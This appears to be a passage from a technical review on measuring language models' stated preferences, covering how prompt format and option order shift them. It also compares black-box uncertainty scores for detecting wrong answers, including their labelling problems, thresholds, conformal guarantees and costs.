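Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a survey of 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. GPT-4 drafted these scenarios, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three human annotators found clear. In the other 680, including the one about the dying parent, neither action is clearly better.

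The researchers presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. One template asked the model to answer "A" or "B", another asked it to repeat the action it chose, and the third asked it to say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. The researchers drew ten samples per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, all at a temperature of 1, and used a program to match each reply to an action.

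The share of samples that choose action $a$ under form $z$ estimates its probability, $p(a\mid z)$, which the paper calls the action likelihood. Averaging over the set of forms $Z$ gives the marginal action likelihood:

$$\bar p(a)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}p(a\mid z)$$

The result depends on which forms the researchers include and how they weight them, and Scherrer and colleagues gave all six the same weight. Two further measures show where the uncertainty comes from:

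$$\text{QF-E}=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid z)\bigr),\qquad \text{QF-C}=1-\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)$$

QF-E is the average entropy within a form, and QF-C measures consistency between forms. They come from the entropy split described earlier, so the total entropy $H(\bar p)$ equals QF-E plus $1-\text{QF-C}$. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, both measures range from 0 to 1.

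Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Several of the smallest models had high total entropy even in clear scenarios, and the split is useful here because it separates two patterns. Three OpenAI models were fairly certain under each question form but changed their choice from one form to another. Small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain under every form.

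Seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios. Their total entropy averaged about 0.7, which corresponds to an 80–20 split. The choices of GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also correlated strongly, at 0.75 or more for every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences caused this, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

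### How the format affects the answers

Political questionnaires show how much an apparent opinion can depend on how a researcher asks for it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models used prompts that pushed them to pick an answer. Without that instruction, all ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often failed to choose an answer, and four never chose one. Of 100 such replies that they checked, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion.

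The researchers then forced the models to choose an answer and changed only the wording of the opening question, for instance from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Across ten versions at a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. Mistral 7B did the same with 14. Both models stayed in the test's "libertarian left" quarter throughout, but each model's position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the test.

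Asking for free text instead of a multiple-choice answer changed the majority answer from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never the other way. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format itself seems to bias the answers. Averaging over paraphrases within a single format would not remove this bias.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found similar effects in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the answer scale or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries.

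*CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. The position of a response had a negligible effect on their choices. But this result pools the models, so one model's bias towards early options could cancel another's bias towards late ones.

Wording is harder to control than order. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared terms favoured by opposing sides of political debates and found that the choice of term shifted the stance of every model tested, though part of the shift may reflect real differences in meaning between the terms.

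### Fitting a utility to many choices

The strongest case that models have stable preferences comes from studying many choices together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

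They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\quad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it chooses each outcome half the time.

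Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better, and these models produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. For the largest models, the estimated chance of a cycle in a random set of three outcomes was below 1%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and different wordings of the question.

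These correlations are compatible with the instability that Röttger and colleagues found, because a correlation over many outcomes is weak evidence about any one choice. Suppose ten outcomes have evenly spaced utilities and a rewording swaps the utilities of two neighbours. The old and new utilities still have a correlation of 0.99, but the model's choice between those two outcomes has reversed.

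Researchers also disagree about leaving out a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when 24 models were asked for their preferences and could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases.

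These results show that forced choice hides a response that models often give, but not that the forced choices are arbitrary. If GPT-4o had chosen between countries at random, all of them would have had about the same average over many comparisons. A model may have learned to declare all lives equal and still favour some countries when it has to choose, so neither format alone is enough to describe its behaviour.

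### What an average of 0.5 can mean

Suppose a town can fund a library or a park, and a researcher asks three imaginary models which one the town should fund. The researcher uses two wordings and presents the options in both orders. The table gives the share of samples in which the model chose the library.

| Model | Wording 1, library first | Wording 1, park first | Wording 2, library first | Wording 2, park first | Average |
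|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Choice depends on the wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third model is not indifferent, because it always chooses the library under one wording and the park under the other. But a utility function fitted to the averages would represent all three models as indifferent, and the total entropy is 1 bit for each.

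QF-E is 1 for the model that chooses at random and 0 for both the model that always picks the first option and the model that depends on wording. QF-C is 0 for these last two models because it doesn't distinguish a change of order from a change of wording. Averaging over the two orders within each wording separates them. The model that always picks the first option then scores 0.5 for both wordings, while the model that depends on wording scores 1 for one wording and 0 for the other.

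Mazeika and colleagues averaged over orders, so if they used only the first wording, their utilities would show the third model firmly in favour of the library. A researcher would find the reversal by fitting utilities separately for each wording and comparing individual pairs as well as the overall correlation.

Missing answers can also produce an average of 0.5. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the utility-fitting procedure, counts each unreadable response as half a vote for each option. Scherrer and colleagues likewise entered 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a question form. A model that refused every time would then look the same as one that chose at random, so researchers have to report the refusal rate separately.

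### Whether always choosing "A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option comes first. It chooses the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. Across many models, averaging over orders also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

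A model that has both a preference and a bias towards "A" could give the same answers. Suppose the car is worth $4,000 to the model, and the label "A" adds the equivalent of $2,000 to an option. If the alternative is $3,000, the model picks the option labelled "A" in both orders, although it values the car $1,000 more. With $10,000 or $1,000, the difference in value is larger than the bias, so the order doesn't matter. Averaging over orders would also improve the fit here, because it cancels the bias.

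Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, offer a way to tell the two explanations apart. They call a preference robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and also favours it at temperature 1. If the order decides the choice at temperature 0, they measure how often the model picks a given option at temperature 1, averaged over both orders. An average of 0.5 indicates indifference, and any other value indicates a fragile preference.

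In the paper's example, option $a$ has a utility of 5, option $b$ has a utility of 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4, $b$ wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% of the time when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, $b$ wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for $b$.

Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose a paint colour for a child's room from each of four sets. At a temperature of zero, each model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time in every set. At a temperature of 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour set showed a significant preference for one colour. Models that chose by position therefore often did have a colour preference. This test cannot be run on models whose temperature is fixed.

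Another solution is to estimate the effect of position directly. *DIAL* (2026) gives each option a score $s$ and adds a separate term $b$ for coming first:

$$P(i\text{ chosen}\mid i\text{ first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+b)}}$$

When $i$ comes second, $b$ is subtracted instead. Position then changes the probabilities most when the two scores are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in economic choices, where position bias was concentrated on pairs of options with similar utilities.

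### Firm answers that change with the presentation

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared changes caused by presentation with those caused by sampling. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault, at a temperature of 0.4. The researchers repeated each original three times, then made small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, or retold the story in a neutral first-person or third-person voice. The table shows percentages of verdicts.

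| Model | Three repeats not unanimous | Changed after a small edit | Changed after retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |

Small edits changed verdicts about as often as repeating the same prompt did, but retelling the story changed many more. Verdicts that varied across repeats were more likely to change under a new presentation. But even when about 98% of repeated samples gave the same verdict, the predicted chance that a new presentation would change it was 15% to 25%, depending on the model.

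Two reviewers found that the central conflict was unchanged in all 100 altered stories they checked. A retelling can still justify a different verdict, since a third-person narrator may make one party's account look like established fact. Moving the instructions to the system message avoids this problem because the story stays the same. In a test on 100 unaltered stories, moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. The researchers had balanced that sample across types of verdict, which gave extra weight to the less stable types, so the rates would probably be lower on the full set.

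In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes instead of the presentation. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. If a model's choices are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

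GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 met it in 76% without reasoning and 80% with it. Both models ranked the seven versions correctly at least 98% of the time when they compared them directly. For most choices, nearly all the trials favoured one option, so indifference does not explain the failures. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, which conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale.

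A series of seven versions fails this standard if the win rate drops by even one win in 20 trials. But a model that rejects all seven versions still passes, because its win rate never falls. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's win rates were unusually flat, so part of its high score may reflect choices that did not respond to the improvements at all.

Choices can also conflict when the prompt stays fixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose half the samples follow the ranking A, B, C and the other half follow B, C, A. The model then seems indifferent between A and B, and between A and C, but it always chooses B over C. A single ranking with the same amount of noise for every option cannot produce this pattern.

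The researchers tested seven open models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, they rejected the hypothesis that a model's choices came from a single ranking with uniform noise. The choices remained inconsistent when they analysed each wording and order separately. Their statistical model combines several rankings and includes a separate probability of choosing at random. On the moral dilemmas, it needed the equivalent of about four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B but one for Gemma 4 31B.

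This test does not fully rule out the kind of utilities Mazeika and colleagues use, which allow a different variance for each outcome. A single set of utilities with a very large variance for A would explain the pattern in the A, B, C example. It would not explain a true cycle, such as the one Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B's choices of whom to sacrifice. The model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

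Training can make choices more stable without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments graded by the model itself, then tested it on the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. On another test, which presents a conflict from each party's point of view, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards.

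## How well the scores predict errors, and what they cost

When questions have an answer key, researchers can measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only the text a model produces. They tested the methods on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, all of which are now less capable than the leading models. Of the four question sets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA (conversations about a passage) were open-ended, and TruthfulQA was multiple choice.

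Each model answered 500 questions from each set. Methods based on sampling used five samples at a temperature of 1, and most of these methods scored a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-5.1 graded the answers to the open questions. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of model and open question set.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities, averaged over five samples | 0.825 |
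| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 |
| Average entailment between samples ($U_{\mathrm{Deg}}$) | 0.782 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 |
| SPUQ (rewording) | 0.776 |
| Stated probabilities, one response | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 |
| Inv-Entropy (rewording) | 0.756 |

The scores based on agreement predict errors about equally well. GPT-5-mini got only about 58 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, so the AUROCs for that model and question set have a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Small differences in AUROC for a single model and question set are therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another.

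Inv-Entropy performed best in the tests by Song and colleagues, described earlier, but came last of 11 sampling methods here. Kernel language entropy did well here but scored far below chance in their tests, which supports the suspicion that they computed or applied it incorrectly.

Semantic entropy averaged 0.769 on the smallest model and 0.717 on GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest the average is lower on GPT-5-mini because it words the same answer in more varied ways, which confuses the comparison. Another possible reason is that its remaining errors are more consistent, as earlier studies of reasoning found.

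### Rewording against repetition

SPUQ and SelfCheckGPT are the fairest pair for comparing rewording with repetition, because both compare one answer with the rest. SPUQ used the original question and four rewordings, while SelfCheckGPT used repeated samples. SPUQ had the higher AUROC in six of the 12 cases. Its largest lead was on TriviaQA with GPT-5-mini, 0.786 against 0.724. On CoQA, it trailed for three of the four models, including two by 0.06.

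Besides rewording, the two methods differ in how they compare answers. SPUQ used embeddings, while SelfCheckGPT used an entailment model, which generally did better in this study. The next table therefore adds a score that averages the embedding similarity of ordinary samples.

| Question set | Rewording, embeddings (SPUQ) | Repetition, entailment (SelfCheckGPT) | Repetition, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
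| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| HotpotQA | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| CoQA | 0.728 | 0.763 | 0.757 |

When both methods use embeddings, rewording does better for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but worse for all four on CoQA. This comparison is also imperfect, because the third score is an average over all pairs of samples, not a score for one answer. Still, it suggests that rewording helps on questions that stand alone, and that SPUQ's way of comparing answers understates the benefit.

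CoQA may be different because its questions depend on earlier turns of the conversation. Rewording a short follow-up such as "What did he do next?" can easily make it refer to a different person or event, and the answers then differ because the question has changed.

### Asking the model as well as counting its answers

The best method of asking for confidence in a single response scored slightly higher than semantic entropy, which needs five samples. In this method, the model lists several candidate answers, adds "none of the above", and gives them probabilities that sum to 1. Asking the model to reason and then give a percentage had an AUROC of 0.72, and interpreting phrases such as "fairly sure" had 0.70. Listing alternatives may help because the model has to compare them.

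Averaging the stated probabilities over five samples raised the AUROC from 0.771 to 0.825. Part of this gain probably comes from agreement among the samples, since Wang and Zhang note that a few inconsistent samples lower the averaged confidence. The procedure can also select a different final answer, so the two AUROCs are not computed on exactly the same answers.

Averaging can make scores worse when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, where GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of questions correctly, averaging its stated probabilities lowered the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.727. For the simple percentage, averaging raised the expected calibration error from 1% to 11%, because occasional disagreement made the score too low.

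*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. The combined score is the average of the agreement rate and the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer.

| Field | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
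|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| STEM, including health and economics | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, including law and business | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In each field, two samples with both agreement and stated confidence did better on average than eight samples with either signal alone. This also held for 14 of the 17 individual sets. Law was one of the exceptions because stated confidence was only a little better than chance there, so adding it to agreement helped less.

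Agreement and stated confidence complement each other partly because agreement produces many ties. With two samples, the agreement rate can only be 0.5 or 1. Suppose both samples agree on 80% of the questions a model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Agreement then has an AUROC of 0.70, and 44% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. If stated confidence is used to break the ties and orders 70% of those pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.79. Stated confidence can also be low when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time, an error that agreement cannot detect.

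SteerConf was the strongest hybrid in Wang and Zhang's comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.826. It asks each question under several instructions, from very cautious to very confident, and multiplies the average stated confidence, a measure of how steady the confidence is across instructions, and the share of answers that match the most common one. If five instructions produce confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the steadiness is 0.90. If four of the five answers agree, the score is $0.8\times0.90\times0.8=0.58$. The instructions affected GPT-5-mini too strongly on CoQA, where the calibration error reached 44%.

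DiNCo, which had an AUROC of 0.817, corrects for high confidence in several incompatible answers. Suppose a model gives the years 1932, 1934 and 1928 confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 when asked about each. DiNCo divides the 0.9 for 1932 by the total, 1.8, to get 0.5, then averages this with the agreement rate. Chen and Mueller's older combination, which uses the model's own judgment of whether its answer is correct, had an AUROC of 0.776, so adding a second signal does not always help much.

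When token probabilities are available, they can replace the model's stated confidence. Vashurin and colleagues' product score, for example, multiplies an answer's token uncertainty by its dissimilarity to the sampled answers. Token probabilities apply to only one wording, while the samples show whether other likely answers have the same meaning. On question answering with three base models, the product had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.63 for length-adjusted token probability alone and 0.40 to 0.48 for semantic entropy.

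Multiplying the two uncertainties gives zero whenever all the samples match the answer, however improbable that answer was. Hobelsberger and colleagues mention taking the larger of the two instead, which would flag such an answer but also reject more correct ones. In their tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the product offered little improvement in AUROC over token probability. Both scored 0.841 on TriviaQA, and on grade-school maths the product scored 0.786 against 0.838 for token probability. The product improved calibration on three of four question sets but required ten extra samples.

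Multiple-choice questions allow another approach, because the model can consider every option. One method, T3, prompts the model to explain why each option might be correct, then to assign probabilities given all the explanations. Its average AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.858, compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy. But DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 78% with ordinary answers to 66% with T3, perhaps because the explanations made wrong options more persuasive.

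### Faulty labels and the length of answers

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared seven ways of assigning these labels, using four models, four question sets and eight uncertainty methods. Changing only the labels changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods.

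One widely used label, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and penalises extra words. Suppose the reference is "1932" and the model writes "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932". Only one of the answer's seven words matches the reference, so this correct answer scores 0.25 and is labelled wrong under the usual cutoff of 0.5.

This error favours some uncertainty methods over others. Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long answers, so it gives the example above low confidence and appears to have detected an error. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length, used alone as a score, was competitive under word-overlap labels but ranked last when a language model assigned the labels. They list the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy among the studies that used ROUGE-L.

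The researchers also had people grade 450 answers, with four annotators for each. Language-model judges agreed most closely with these annotators. But if the same model also helps compute the uncertainty score, its biases can affect both the grades and the score.

Label errors unrelated to the score move AUROC towards 0.5, and the effect is larger when a model is accurate. Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right, a score has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the judge mislabels 2% of answers at random. About 28% of the answers marked wrong are then actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.72. Grading errors could therefore explain some of the low figures for GPT-5-mini on CoQA.

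### Turning a score into a decision

Anyone who uses a score has to decide which values are good enough. They first collect questions with known answers and record the model's score on each and whether its answer was right. They then fit a curve that converts a score into an estimated chance of being right. In the test by Arana and colleagues, for example, an agreement rate of 1 would become 0.905, and a rate of 0.8 would become less than 0.5.

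The next step is to choose a threshold and withhold answers below it. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$, answering is worthwhile when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A wrong answer that does four times as much harm as a correct one does good requires a confidence of at least 0.8.

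Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and its most common answers have the following results.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Right | Share answered at this threshold | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 50 | 46 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 or 9 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14% |
| 6 or 7 | 15 | 7 | 85% | 21% |
| 5 or fewer | 15 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Requiring at least eight matching samples cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. It withholds 20 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. No threshold can reduce the error rate below 8%, because all the samples agree on four wrong answers as well as 46 right ones.

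Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, report a similar trade-off on CoQA for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their figures imply an error rate of about 30% if the models answer every question. They use a score related to semantic entropy that gives more weight to important words.

| Highest error rate allowed | Actual error rate | Share answered |
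|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.1% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 64.1% |
| 15% | 14.3% | 46.2% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 28.4% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.6% |

Halving the error rate meant withholding more than half of the answers. At the 5% limit, no threshold was acceptable in 16% of trials.

### What statistical guarantees promise

A threshold that looks safe on the labelled questions can fail on new ones. If 15 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the estimated error rate of 15% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Choosing the threshold that accepts the most answers while staying within the error limit makes this worse, because such a threshold is more likely to have met the limit by luck. Lin and Dong tested this rule by splitting their data at random 100 times, with a limit of 15%. The error rate on new questions exceeded the limit in 61% to 72% of splits, depending on the model and question set, and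 in 68% to 93% when they always accepted the more certain half of the answers.

One remedy is to require a pessimistic estimate of the error rate to stay below the limit. When that estimate was an exact 95% confidence bound, the error rate exceeded 15% in only 1% to 3% of splits, but the models answered fewer questions.

Lin and Dong propose a less strict rule, for which they report the trade-off in the table above. As printed, however, the rule would reject every answer unless many tied for the top score. It adds a safety margin roughly equal to one extra wrong answer, and it requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, including one that accepts a single answer. At that threshold, the margin alone exceeds the 15% limit, even if the answer is right. The published figures must therefore come from a different version of the rule.

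Conformal prediction is a better-established way to obtain a guarantee. It compares a new question's score with the scores from a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. With 99 calibration scores, and a new question from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This holds regardless of the model or the shape of the distribution.

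Standard conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This differs from guaranteeing that at most 10% of accepted single answers are wrong. Related methods are designed to provide the second guarantee, including one in Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*.

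Their example is a question about the capital of Australia. Nine of ten sampled answers are Sydney and one is Canberra. The method groups the answers by embeddings and computes a semantic entropy of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cutoff from the calibration set is 0.58, so a system using the 0.55 score would answer "Sydney". The method then raises the entropy to 0.62 because the groups are loose, so the system declines to answer.

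The adjustment cannot help if all ten sampled answers are Sydney, because they form one group and the entropy $u$ is zero. The formula multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$ by a factor, so the result is still zero. The guarantee can still hold, because it limits the average error rate and does not ensure that any particular error is caught.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If a system with a 15% limit accepts equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it could be wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. The guarantee covers only what the labels count as an error. Karimi and colleagues label an answer correct if its embedding is close enough to that of the reference answer, and Lin and Dong use word overlap on CoQA, so both have the labelling problems described above.

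Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the calibration set. A threshold chosen using trivia questions has no guarantee for medical questions, and changing the model, prompt or temperature can also invalidate it.

### What the answers and comparisons cost

Sampling several answers multiplies the compute needed for each question. Comparing the answers adds more, because $k$ answers form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Checking each pair for entailment in both directions takes two calls to an entailment model, so ten answers (45 pairs) need 90 calls and twenty answers (190 pairs) need 380. The table assumes one-sentence answers.

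| Method | Answers to generate | Entailment calls |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with stated confidence | 1 | 0 |
| One answer checked for contradiction by ten samples | 11 | 10 |
| Every pair among ten samples, both directions | 10 | 90 |

Clustering ten answers for semantic entropy usually takes fewer calls, down to 18 if all the answers match. Answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters can be clustered without any calls. Paraphrasing the question adds requests to write the new versions and to check their meaning.

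With reasoning models, generating the answers usually takes far more computation than comparing them. If each response takes 5,000 tokens, ten samples take 50,000, but the entailment model processes only the short final answers. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They found that two samples with stated confidence can do better than eight without it, which reduces the computation by about three quarters.

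A semantic entropy probe avoids sampling when the system is in use. Developers first sample many answers to a set of training questions and compute the semantic entropy of each question. They then train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether that entropy is high or low. For a new question, the classifier needs only the activations from a single pass through the model.

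Training such a probe requires no answer key, unlike training one to predict correctness. But because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it learns to rate an error as certain when the model repeats it consistently. It also needs the model's activations, so it does not work on black-box models.

### Other languages and very small models

A probe may fail on unfamiliar material, such as a new language. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct from the activations of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the classifiers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The classifiers did better than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in every language, though they had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers.

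The models did much worse in languages with less training text, but error detection seemed to decline less. The table gives approximate averages for classifiers trained and tested in the same language.

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of places | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| STEM, four options | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
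| Humanities, four options | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detection is relatively robust. This is true for the capitals, but less so for the multiple-choice questions once guessing is taken into account. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5. On the STEM questions, the margins over guessing fell by about half, from 36 points to 17 for accuracy and from 0.30 to 0.16 for AUROC.

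Accepted answers become less reliable when the model's accuracy falls, even if the AUROC stays the same. If a threshold accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on questions about capitals in both English and Bengali, 87% of accepted answers would be right in English but only 44% in Bengali, so a guarantee calibrated on the English questions would fail on the Bengali ones.

Classifiers trained only on English also transferred poorly to other languages. For the version based on attention scores, the average AUROC on capitals fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

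Evidence on very small models is weaker. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with about 0.4 to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, average token entropy was almost zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Semantic entropy from five samples still varied, and Mudgal used it to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. This method was the most accurate of seven approaches in 13 of the 35 combinations, and used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

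The token entropy and the repeated samples are hard to reconcile. In one example, a model answers "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal reports that each token in such answers had a probability above 0.999. At the study's temperature of 0.7, the chance that any of five samples would start with another letter should be below 0.5%. Either the token entropy is wrong or the samples came from a different procedure. Some models also scored between 0% and 8% on a task with two options, where guessing would give 50%, so the program probably misread many answers. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions.

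One of the small models, Gemma3 1B, rarely varied its answers on any question set, although it was wrong on 35% to 60% of the questions. Its semantic entropy stayed near zero, so the system had no signal for choosing which questions to pass on.
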